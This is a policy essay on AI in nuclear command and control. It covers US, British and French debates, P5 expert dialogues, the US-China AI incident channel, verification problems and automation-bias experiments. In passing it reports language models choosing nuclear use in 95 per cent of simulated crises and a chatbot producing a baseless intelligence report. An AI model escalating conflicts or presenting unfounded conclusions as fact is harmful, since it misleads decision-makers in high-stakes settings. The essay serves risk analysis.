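Few American strategists call for a dead hand, but many want the country's defences to change faster. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that the United States designed its current defence programme before capable AI existed, and that the programme cannot by itself protect the country against AI-enabled threats. NTI (2025), a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants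 nuclear modernisation to emphasise innovation over replacing Cold War systems with newer copies, and proposes a national commission on the subject.

Depp and Scharre also want some AI in nuclear operations. They think it could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient, but they worry about how people and software would share the work. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq even though human operators were in the loop. Depp and Scharre argue that people cannot passively watch a machine for hours, then notice its one mistake and take over.

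They also show how a small choice of wording could matter. Suppose a program detects signs that a crew is fuelling a missile. An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more information. But if the program reports "preparing to launch", it has added a conclusion about the enemy's intentions, and the analyst may not realise that this conclusion didn't come from the sensors.

One safeguard they suggest is a "dual algorithm" rule, modelled on the existing American practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. Two AI systems, built differently and trained on different data, would have to agree. This would make it harder for an enemy to fool both with the same trick. The rule would help less if engineers trained both systems on simulated attacks that shared a mistaken assumption. Engineers would have to rely heavily on simulations because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

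Depp and Scharre would also keep nuclear weapons off drones that can return to base. Launching a missile is a decision to attack, but a government could send out a nuclear-armed drone only as a warning and then lose contact with it. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it.

### False confidence and bad data

Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, is more pessimistic. He accepts that AI could improve early warning, but thinks its dangers would probably outweigh its benefits if it greatly shortened decision times or reduced the human role in a launch.

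He is especially worried about errors that spread from one system to another. For example, an image-recognition program might mistake some lorries for missile launchers. A second program might then count an unusual number of launchers leaving their base, and a third might raise its estimate of the chance of an attack, even though only the first had made a mistake. Even quite reliable programs can form an unreliable chain. If each of the three were right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only about 86 per cent of the time.

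Enemies could also cause the first error deliberately. Shanahan expects them to use AI to corrupt the judgement of senior leaders, perhaps with a faked recording of a general or false messages that imitate signs of an approaching war. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. He is also wary of AI agents, which can carry out tasks across several networks with little supervision, because he thinks it is much harder to enforce limits on an agent than to give it a task.

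Shanahan accepts AI in some parts of the nuclear enterprise and expects it to be very useful in designing warheads and keeping them safe. He differs from Depp and Scharre mostly in emphasis. They ask which uses would make deterrence more stable, while he wants a much more thorough study of the risks first.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out a theory in which the gap between AI's actual progress and what governments believe about it influences how much risk they take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces. A government that overrates AI might install it too early. It might also overrate a rival's AI and rush to catch up.

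By June 2026 there was less sign of a rush to nuclear AI than some had feared. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their earlier argument and found that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. They also counted China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control as modest progress of the kind they had asked for.

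This is reassuring about the formal nuclear command system, but less so if Shanahan is right, because he expects intelligence analysis to be one of the ways AI influences nuclear decisions without anyone noticing.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

Some writers think the specialists are worrying about the wrong thing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) criticises studies such as one from King's College London, in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Its main objection is that no government would let a model make that decision.

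The argument is partly political. Presidents would not let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice, so they would hardly let one decide on nuclear war, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. The argument is also technical, since an enemy could manipulate the data and there has never been a two-sided nuclear war to train a model on.

The article also argues that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of which they had to find and track first. Nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen long in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. (The study covered published requests, so it could have missed a secret programme.)

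AI Frontiers expects AI to make nuclear war more likely by speeding up arms races, spreading false information and enabling weapons that arrive with less warning. The article argues that leaders today treat second place in AI as total defeat, which makes them more frightened and more willing to spend. By contrast, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 before the First World War and still considered itself a serious competitor. The article would prioritize limits on hypersonic weapons over symbolic promises about AI.

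Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, takes a more alarmed view in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He thinks that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because AI may distort both the information people receive and the choices they consider. An algorithm might leave the more imaginative or diplomatic options off a list it draws up for commanders under pressure, and even a president who would never obey a machine could still choose from that list.

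This is a good reply to the political part of the sceptical case. Leaders may well reject AI advice that conflicts with their own judgement, but AI can influence that judgement long before they make a decision.

The argument about military need also leaves out how AI built for conventional war can increase the danger of nuclear war, even if it has no role in nuclear command. The article describes American drones hunting for hidden Iranian missiles and destroying them before they could fire. Chinese strategists fear that the United States could use similar tools against their mobile nuclear missiles.

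AI Frontiers probably overstates the loss of time when it estimates that hypersonic weapons would cut the time a leader has to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Gliding weapons fly low enough that ground radars detect them late, but a large rocket launches them, and a state with infrared satellites can detect it. The sceptics argue convincingly that no government is about to let AI launch nuclear weapons. They have a weaker answer to Shanahan, who has long worried more about the information AI gives the people in charge.

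### Britain: the Lords and the ministry

In December 2023, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee thought the weaknesses of current AI and the risk of escalation were especially concerning in nuclear command. According to *Aspiration vs reality*, Parliament's summary of the report, the committee warned that someone could hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and that users might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. It wanted Britain to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

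In the UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers repeated their promise of human political control over nuclear weapons, said they were encouraging other nuclear states to do the same, and offered more international dialogue. They neither accepted nor rejected the prohibition. They may have been avoiding the question, since elsewhere in the document they told the committee plainly when they disagreed.

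Ministers' reasons for refusing to give the committee an official definition of autonomous weapons suggest why. They refused partly because campaigners might use any definition as the starting point for a ban. They added that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while pursuing unsafe projects themselves. The same reasoning would count against a ban on AI in nuclear command, since Britain would struggle to check whether Russia was obeying it.

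A ban would also depend on the United States. Britain's warning radar is part of an American network, so British ministers could not keep AI out of their warning data without American agreement.

Not every member of the Lords wanted more caution. In the April debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), one committee member urged the government not to let "undue caution" hold back progress. Another speaker wanted the Royal Navy to "proceed with speed". Both meant military AI in general rather than nuclear command.

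The difference between ministers and specialists goes back further. *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Saltini, 2023), written for the European Leadership Network, compared official British documents with independent writing. Officials acknowledged risks such as malfunction and automation bias but analysed them only briefly, and gave more weight to the advantages of AI. When the Ministry of Defence discussed danger at length, it often focused on other countries. It expected their "appetite for risk" to lead them to use AI in ways Britain would find unacceptable, and to attack British systems by corrupting data or hardware.

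Saltini found that independent experts gave far more detail on how Britain's own systems, or any nuclear state's, could fail. Some argued that machine learning was too unpredictable for nuclear command and that older, rule-based software could handle any further automation. She also quotes the point that human errors rarely recur in the same way, whereas many copies of an AI system could fail at once and keep failing.

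The same passage mentions that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, officers at Vandenberg, California, followed their routine and went ahead with a missile test without asking whether it was wise at such a moment. The example is meant to show the danger of software that cannot understand context, although humans made this mistake. Another work in the survey argues the opposite, that AI could help commanders avoid human failings such as groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy.

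Later British work has stayed between these positions. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, argued that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to calm a crisis. But she stressed the risk of false alarms and the shortage of data from real nuclear crises. A program trained on data from peacetime or other kinds of crisis might misread the signals in a nuclear one. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness warned that an attacker could use AI to hack or deceive a warning system into reporting a nuclear strike.

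### France: a subject few people discuss

Fayet (2023) surveyed the French debate for the same network in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* and found that there was very little. None of the official documents she examined dealt directly with AI in nuclear command, and only a few academic or think-tank papers did. France had no equivalent of the English-language books on the subject.

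She gives three main reasons. Few people in France study these questions, and many of them considered the technology too immature to take seriously in research or doctrine. The French debate on deterrence is also conservative, and most officials working on it regarded AI as a "non-subject" that would spoil the purity of deterrence.

Fayet describes two attitudes that lead people to avoid discussing AI in nuclear command. Some think using it there would be so dangerous that even discussing it could cause trouble. Others are sure that France would never allow it, so they see nothing to discuss. Disarmament campaigners have complained about this silence, and Fayet calls the approach "prudish" and thinks it will harm France in the long run.

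The little French writing that exists is mostly about other countries. Benjamin Hautecouverture, a researcher at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique in Paris, thought commanders were more likely to rely too much on algorithms that had been right many times than armed forces were to remove people from decisions. Fayet applies this to nuclear states that doubt their second-strike forces. These states might invest heavily in AI detection and be ready to launch on warning as soon as the software confirmed an attack. France could then suffer the consequences of a false alarm in another country's system.

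General Pierre Réal, writing as an officer in senior military training, warned that an enemy might boast about how much of its nuclear force it had handed over to AI. If French leaders believed the boast, they might hold back for fear of setting off a system that nobody could control. Réal called this "self-dissuasion". Since exaggeration could produce this effect, a state would have a reason to keep its real arrangements vague.

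French officials were calmer about their own deterrent. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the French arms procurement agency, told members of parliament that other countries were already using AI to improve early warning, but that this did not challenge the basis of French deterrence. France has no warning satellites and plans to retaliate after an attack, so it has less use for software that saves a few minutes. Réal nevertheless warned against ignoring AI, because French nuclear-armed aircraft must get past enemy defences in much the same way as conventional bombers and could lose that ability if France fell behind.

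Fayet's survey is from November 2023, before President Macron announced a larger arsenal in March 2026. It is unclear whether his announcement has made the French more willing to discuss AI. His decision to stop disclosing the size of the stockpile suggests that it has not, since it leaves outside experts with less information. More warheads could help France overcome better missile defences, but would do little to protect a submarine that an enemy had already found.

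### Could AI expose the submarines?

Missile submarines matter to all three countries, but experts disagree about the technology itself. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, warned Americans to prepare for sensors becoming so common that their submarines are vulnerable. She expects uncrewed underwater vessels to map the seabed and follow submarines. A September 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, likewise argued that AI, drones and networks of sensors were reducing submarines' ability to hide. British concern is older than the current interest in AI. BASIC's *Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Future of SSBNs*, the record of an earlier London conference on missile submarines, called for a radical change in how people discuss them.

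The more technical studies are less alarming. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, offered a real improvement. AI can help pick out a faint engine noise from the sounds of waves, whales and merchant ships. Sanchez judged the gain small and saw no serious near-term threat to submarines that can survive today.

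Stefanick (2025) argues that the defender can use the same technologies. A navy could, for example, send its own drones ahead of a submarine to check whether anyone is following it. He expects protection to improve faster than the threat, and thinks finding and attacking these submarines will remain expensive.

Sanchez and Stefanick have the better evidence for now, because they compare particular methods of detection, while the warnings are mostly extrapolations from a general trend. But even a small risk would not affect the three countries equally. If an enemy had a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of finding any given submarine when it attacked, a country with one submarine at sea would have the same chance of losing it. A country with five at sea would have about a one-in-3,000 chance of losing them all, if each search were independent.

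A breakthrough in detection would probably expose several submarines at once, so the larger fleet would be less safe than this calculation suggests, though still safer than a single boat. The United States has many submarines, as well as silos and bombers. France also has aircraft, while Britain has only its submarines.

### Which danger comes first

| State | Error in its own systems | A rival's AI | Exposure of its submarines |
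|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First for Shanahan, and prominent in Depp and Scharre | First for Generous and colleagues | Disputed; technical studies see little near-term danger |
| United Kingdom | First for most independent experts | First for the Ministry of Defence | A concern for some academics and campaigners |
| France | Officials rely on human control to prevent it | First for officials and officers | Raised by a few researchers |

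Britain has the most to lose if submarines become easier to find, but its government's reply to the Lords does not mention this danger. Ministers may be confident in their submarines, or they may not want to advertise a weakness, since deterrence depends on rivals believing that the submarines will survive. Corentin Brustlein, then at the French think tank Ifri, warned that AI could make submarines easier to find and so push nuclear states to use their weapons sooner.

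Part of the difference between the countries comes from who does the writing. In Britain and the United States, independent experts concentrate on errors in their own side's systems, while people responsible for defence focus more on rivals. France has few independent experts on the subject, so officials and officers account for more of the debate, which is therefore more about rivals. A larger French research community might well produce warnings like Shanahan's.

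## What experts and officials of the five tell each other

Strategists in the five countries mostly write for readers at home, but some have compared their fears in private meetings, usually at the invitation of a think tank or a UN institute. Chinese and American officials have also discussed AI with each other. The table lists the main exchanges.

| Exchange | Date | Who took part | Format | Published account |
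|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Leadership Network project | 2023 | Analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and company representatives from all five | Two workshops, two tabletop exercises | Host's report, no headcount |
| Montreux retreat | 2023 | 14 senior non-governmental experts from all five | Two days of discussion | Host's report, no names |
| Geneva roundtables | December 2023, June 2024 | Non-governmental experts from the five | One session in person, one meeting online | Hosts' summary of the June meeting |
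| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Since October 2019 | American and Chinese experts | Repeated unofficial talks | Papers by participants |
| US-China government talks | May 2024 | Officials | One meeting in Geneva | Separate national accounts |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Officials | Talks, plus a line for warnings | Separate national accounts |

People who think such talks are pointless tend to stay away, so the experts at these meetings are not a representative sample of opinion in their governments. Some participants were former officials with good contacts, but they could not commit a government to anything.

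Russian experts have also become less visible in these exchanges. In March 2024 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held a panel on the European Leadership Network project. According to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), Oleg Shakirov, then at Johns Hopkins University in the United States, presented the Russian view. The busiest exchanges since then have involved only Americans and Chinese. Russian experts may still attend other meetings. The hosts of the June 2024 roundtable named Russia among the countries in their programme but did not publish who joined the call.

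### An open question about nuclear risk

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) invited people from all five countries to a retreat in Montreux to explain how their own state saw nuclear risk. The hosts did not ask about AI, which makes the retreat the best check on how much AI worries nuclear experts. *Nuclear Risks* (Baklitskiy and Opatowski, 2024) summarises the answers without naming speakers.

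| State | Main dangers, according to its own experts |
|---|---|
| China | Escalation between nuclear states; misunderstanding; new proliferation, including the submarine pact between Australia, Britain and the United States; leaders who consider nuclear use rational |
| France | Deliberate escalation based on misperception; weakening norms of restraint; proliferation |
| Russia | A disarming strike with nuclear and conventional weapons; a limited nuclear exchange that gets out of control; proliferation and nuclear terrorism |
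| United Kingdom | Regional conflicts that become linked; states that depart from their published doctrine; accidents where nuclear and conventional forces mix |
| United States | Rivals who doubt American resolve; limited nuclear attacks meant to make it back down; regional crises that draw it in |

None of the five lists includes AI. It came up only in passing, for instance as one of several non-nuclear technologies that complicate the problem. When the group talked about which subjects the five governments could usefully discuss, some wondered whether emerging technology was too ambitious.

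At the 2023 retreat, experts who were free to name any danger mostly named the intentions and actions of other states. This is only weak evidence that they worried less about AI, because they did not rank it against other dangers, and it could worsen several that they listed, such as misperception or a disarming strike. The war in Ukraine also dominated discussion at the time, and AI was much less capable than it is now. The hosts of the other meetings had chosen AI as a topic, so the long lists of AI risks from those meetings are little help in judging how AI compares with other worries.

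Experts at the retreat also differed according to whether they came from a larger or smaller nuclear power. The American, Chinese and Russian experts worried more about specific things rivals were doing to threaten them, while the British and French experts focused on the nuclear order as a whole, including the decay of its rules.

### Playing through a crisis

At the first European Leadership Network workshop, the specialists who had surveyed the British, Chinese, French and Russian literature presented their results. At the second, people from all five states took part in two tabletop exercises, acting out how they would respond to an imagined crisis if they believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system or was using AI-enhanced tools.

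Saltini reports that many players preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and for analysing data. One explanation was that AI gave them more information than they could use, and that leaders under pressure may return to simpler sources.

Players' trust in AI varied. They accepted its advice more readily when it matched what they already believed, so a leader inclined to attack might welcome an aggressive recommendation that a more cautious leader would ignore. Younger participants seemed more willing to trust the output. Players also wanted to understand the AI's reasoning and to have a separate warning system that did not depend on the same AI data.

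These observations are useful but hard to weigh. Saltini does not say how many people played or how many made each choice, so the age difference could come from a few people. The players had also come to a workshop about the dangers of AI in nuclear command, and an officer who has used a program every day for years, and seen it work, might trust it much more.

The published findings from the exercises do not show whether believing that a rival used AI made the players more likely to escalate.

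### A shared principle and a proposed pause

Saltini concluded that all five states saw similar benefits in using AI for surveillance, early warning, decision support and communications. All recognised that operators might trust false or tampered data, and each feared that a rival would adopt advanced AI first. They agreed that machines should never take over nuclear decisions completely. She found much less discussion of AI in supporting systems, even though those systems could affect those decisions.

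The states have different ideas of what "a human in the loop" means. They also differ in how much they publish, with the United States the most open and Russia among the least open. Their research is organised differently too, as China tries to merge civilian and military technology, Russia relies on state direction, and the United States works with private companies that are more separate from the armed forces.

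Saltini also expects a country's nuclear doctrine to affect what it wants from AI. A country that has promised not to use nuclear weapons first would want AI mainly to detect an attack and help it retaliate, while one that might use them first could also want faster advice on when to do so. This is a reasonable deduction from the doctrines, but she does not present it as something participants revealed.

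The speakers at the Vienna panel four months later reached the same conclusions about human control. They were Saltini and three of the people who had written the national surveys for her project, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. One of the three, Fei Su, pointed out that there were no benchmarks for how much AI in nuclear command would be acceptable, or for what a rival would see as escalatory.

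Saltini's main proposal was a moratorium on putting high-risk models, particularly large language models, into the most sensitive parts of nuclear command. Governments would score the model itself on how well people understood it, how reliable it was and how widely it could be applied. They would also score each use on where the model would be placed and how much it could do without supervision. She rates choosing the best route for a message as low impact, suggesting options in a crisis as high impact, and retaliating autonomously as very high impact.

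The scheme usefully treats a maintenance program differently from one that advises a president. But Saltini rates the analysis of sensor data as only a moderate risk, although it could cause a false alarm. She also wants the pause to last until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks are solved. Engineers may never fully understand a very large model, so a government could reasonably suspect that a temporary pause would become permanent. The five have not adopted the scheme.

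### Why the five avoid the subject

Since 2021, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, have brought together experts from the five states under the name Normandy P5 Initiative. After a session on AI and nuclear command went well in December 2023, the hosts made the subject their theme for 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) is the hosts' summary of the June 2024 meeting, which took place online. They warn that it is not a consensus document.

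The experts said the five governments were cautious about discussing the subject because they wanted to protect secrets and keep any advantage over competitors. They said some governments thought the technology was too immature to matter, and some even denied that it carried risks. The hosts do not identify which governments held which view, but these reasons suggest that a government may stay silent either because it sees no danger or because it is building something it does not want to reveal.

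Many participants thought the biggest problem was that leaders would have less time to decide. Like Shanahan, they also worried about the use of AI in leaders' briefings, and they feared that younger staff would trust its results too much. Not knowing what other states were building made tensions worse. States could remedy this by publishing more, but the experts saw little incentive for that while relations were so bad.

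They nevertheless thought that the five leaders could jointly declare that humans would remain responsible for nuclear decisions. The hosts wrote that the five had "already made such statements", either separately or, for the three Western states, together. That was overstated in June 2024, when neither China nor Russia had made any known promise specifically about nuclear weapons. The argument is stronger now that all five have said something similar, but they still have no joint declaration.

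### Washington and Beijing start again

The official US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024 covered the risks of AI, its global governance and other shared concerns, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Six months later, Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. Official contact on AI then nearly stopped. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reported that China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but that nothing followed.

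In May 2026 the US and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, also takes part in its unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The dialogue helped to prepare the 2024 meeting and continued while the officials were not talking, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Each team wrote its own glossary so that the other could see exactly what it meant, and they did not try to agree on one set of definitions, according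 to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

In September 2026 two participants published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had earlier written about American AI threatening China's nuclear forces, wanted AI never to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack a nuclear command system. He also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

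Both authors emphasized cyberattacks, which none of the official promises on human control emphasize. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its network. The other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A military hotline would let a government explain that its AI had acted by accident or without authority.

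Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The proposals may still have had some influence, since the two countries announced an incident channel about two weeks later, but American officials had their own reasons to want one.

### The incident channel

American officials proposed the new US-China arrangement on AI on 20 September 2026, during trade talks in New York. The White House and the Chinese State Council announced it after Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

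Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither part limits what the two countries can build, and that nobody will verify or enforce anything. She therefore treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate.

虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, recounts a mistake that CNN had reported days before the announcement. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he did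 not know of the incident.

The commentary suggests that CNN's report led to the channel. The dates fit, but the two presidents had agreed in May to talk about AI, and neither government has linked the report to the channel.

A channel would also probably not have helped. A government can warn another about an AI failure only once it knows about the failure, and the Americans believed the chatbot's report until the last moment. A person with the time and confidence to check the report prevented the boarding. Calling China beforehand to ask about the cargo might have helped, but it would have revealed a planned military operation.

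The two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. According to 虎嗅网, they had not settled who would decide whether a threat was serious enough to report, and China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. It is unclear whether their officials also held the separate exchange they had promised for November.

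Jiang's hotline is meant for a crisis in which the two sides might have only minutes, but experience with existing hotlines gives reason to doubt that it would work. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days.

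### What each side suspects

Chinese participants at Montreux strongly suspected that the United States wanted the ability to destroy China's nuclear forces in a first strike, even if it could not do so yet. Chinese experts had once wrongly believed that the United States was planning to put nuclear warheads on its hypersonic weapons. Participants thought Washington would struggle to convince China that any change in US nuclear doctrine was real.

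China also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Its suspicion is understandable, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China while asking it to cooperate on safety. American advocates of dialogue can add to that suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials defended the renewed talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it could also give Chinese officials a reason to say less.

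The Western experts at Montreux had doubts too. The Americans were wary of relying on norms that rivals routinely broke, especially for emerging technologies, where discussion tends to focus on rules rather than verifiable limits. The British doubted that China would keep its no-first-use pledge under pressure. The French questioned whether Russia could be trusted to keep new arms control agreements after violating earlier ones.

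Russian experts objected to treating nuclear risk as a separate technical problem. They thought reducing it required ending acute confrontation and respecting each country's core interests. The Geneva roundtable reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a declaration on human control was possible if governments kept it apart from their other disputes. If the Russian government shares its experts' view, it has little reason to accept a separate deal on AI.

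### Why a promise about software is hard to check

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count missiles. Promises about software would be much harder for inspectors to check because software, unlike a missile, is not large, expensive or slow to build.

Suppose China promised that no program could pass on a missile warning without an officer's approval. American visitors might see an officer at a desk with a button, but they would have to study the code to know whether the button controlled the warning. China would have good reason to refuse them access to the code, because anyone who understood the program might learn how to deceive it. Even if China agreed, engineers could replace the program the next day.

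A wider promise, that AI would have no part in informing a president, would be even harder to verify. Inspectors would need access to every intelligence office whose work might reach him, which no government would allow.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Perry World House cites, argue that arms control agreements are rare because the monitoring needed to prove compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses. It is especially difficult to monitor software for compliance without exposing those weaknesses.

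Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date within months. It adds that because much of the technology comes from private companies, governments could refer to testing standards that are already partly public, without describing secret programmes. These are good answers to the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, and they would help governments write an agreement, but they would not help them find out whether a rival was keeping it.

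The Geneva experts suggested research into privacy-enhancing technology, which can let people share or test data without revealing all of it. A state could in principle prove that its program had passed an agreed test while keeping the code secret, but it would still have to show that the program it tested was the one in its command centre. Saltini's idea of a joint laboratory, where the five would try to break one another's AI systems, has the same problem and would also require them to hand over the software they most want to hide.

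### What would reassure them

Participants' requests were mostly modest. At the Geneva roundtable, they wanted the five governments to share their fears about how others might use AI and discuss what assurances they could give. Saltini proposed a similar "fear mapping", which a UN body could organise. Shakirov asked for a shared glossary of AI terms. Such exchanges could correct mistakes like the Chinese belief about hypersonic weapons, though they would not show whether a state was telling the truth.

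The Montreux experts thought that steps outsiders could observe would give stronger reassurance. They suggested that China could keep its nuclear and conventional launch sites apart, publish a ten-year plan with limits on its arsenal, or release a paper explaining how its forces put no first use into practice. One Chinese expert asked the others, especially the United States, to be patient about demanding that China "demonstrate" its policy. Some participants thought that China and Russia might prefer to discuss "deeper predictability" instead of transparency, since a state can make its behaviour easier to anticipate without opening its systems to inspection.

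The British experts said their country trusts a doctrine more when a state's actions and exercises match it. The same test could apply to promises of human control. For example, a state might let foreign observers watch an exercise in which officers have to reject a false alarm from their software. The observers would not learn what was in the code, and the hosts could stage the whole exercise. But a state that regularly trained its officers to disagree with the software would at least be spending time and money on its promise.

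## Surveys and experiments across the five populations

The experts who meet in Geneva or Montreux to discuss AI risk are few and self-selected. Surveys reach thousands of people with no professional interest in the subject, and experiments can record how people use a machine's advice as well as what they say about it. Few of these studies cover all five countries, and most of the recent ones leave out Russia.

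### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how far people rely on AI in a simple military task. (Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the American directive on autonomous weapons.) Horowitz and Kahn looked for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

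About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries: the five nuclear-weapon states, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. In China and Russia the samples covered only urban adults. The fieldwork took place in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Each person went through the same steps:

1. The researchers explained how to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
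2. The participant practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether the answer was right.
3. Ten test rounds followed, the first five easier than the rest. The participant had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In some of the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.
4. A "team member" then recommended an answer. The researchers varied at random whether this was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds no advice came.
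5. The participant kept the first answer or switched. Without advice, the first answer stood.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They listened more to extensively tested advisers. A well-tested human persuaded them slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch their answer on an algorithm's advice. They measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The 16 per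 cent figure is probably based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5.

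Horowitz and Kahn published no results by country. Their statistical model adjusts for country, which removes average differences between, for example, Chinese and French participants before it estimates the effect of background. That is sensible for testing a general theory about people and machines, but the paper cannot show whether Russians defer to AI more than Americans do. They also pooled the answers about attitudes. Across the nine countries, 73 per cent agreed that AI had many beneficial applications, 46 per cent thought it was on balance more accurate than humans, and 43 per cent called it dangerous.

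### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

The earlier experiment tested members of the public, who do not staff warning centres. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

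In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets wrongly followed the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of the cases counted and the public in 9.0 per cent. The cases counted include those in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

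Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of the cases counted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer, so the rejections do not prove distrust of the machine.

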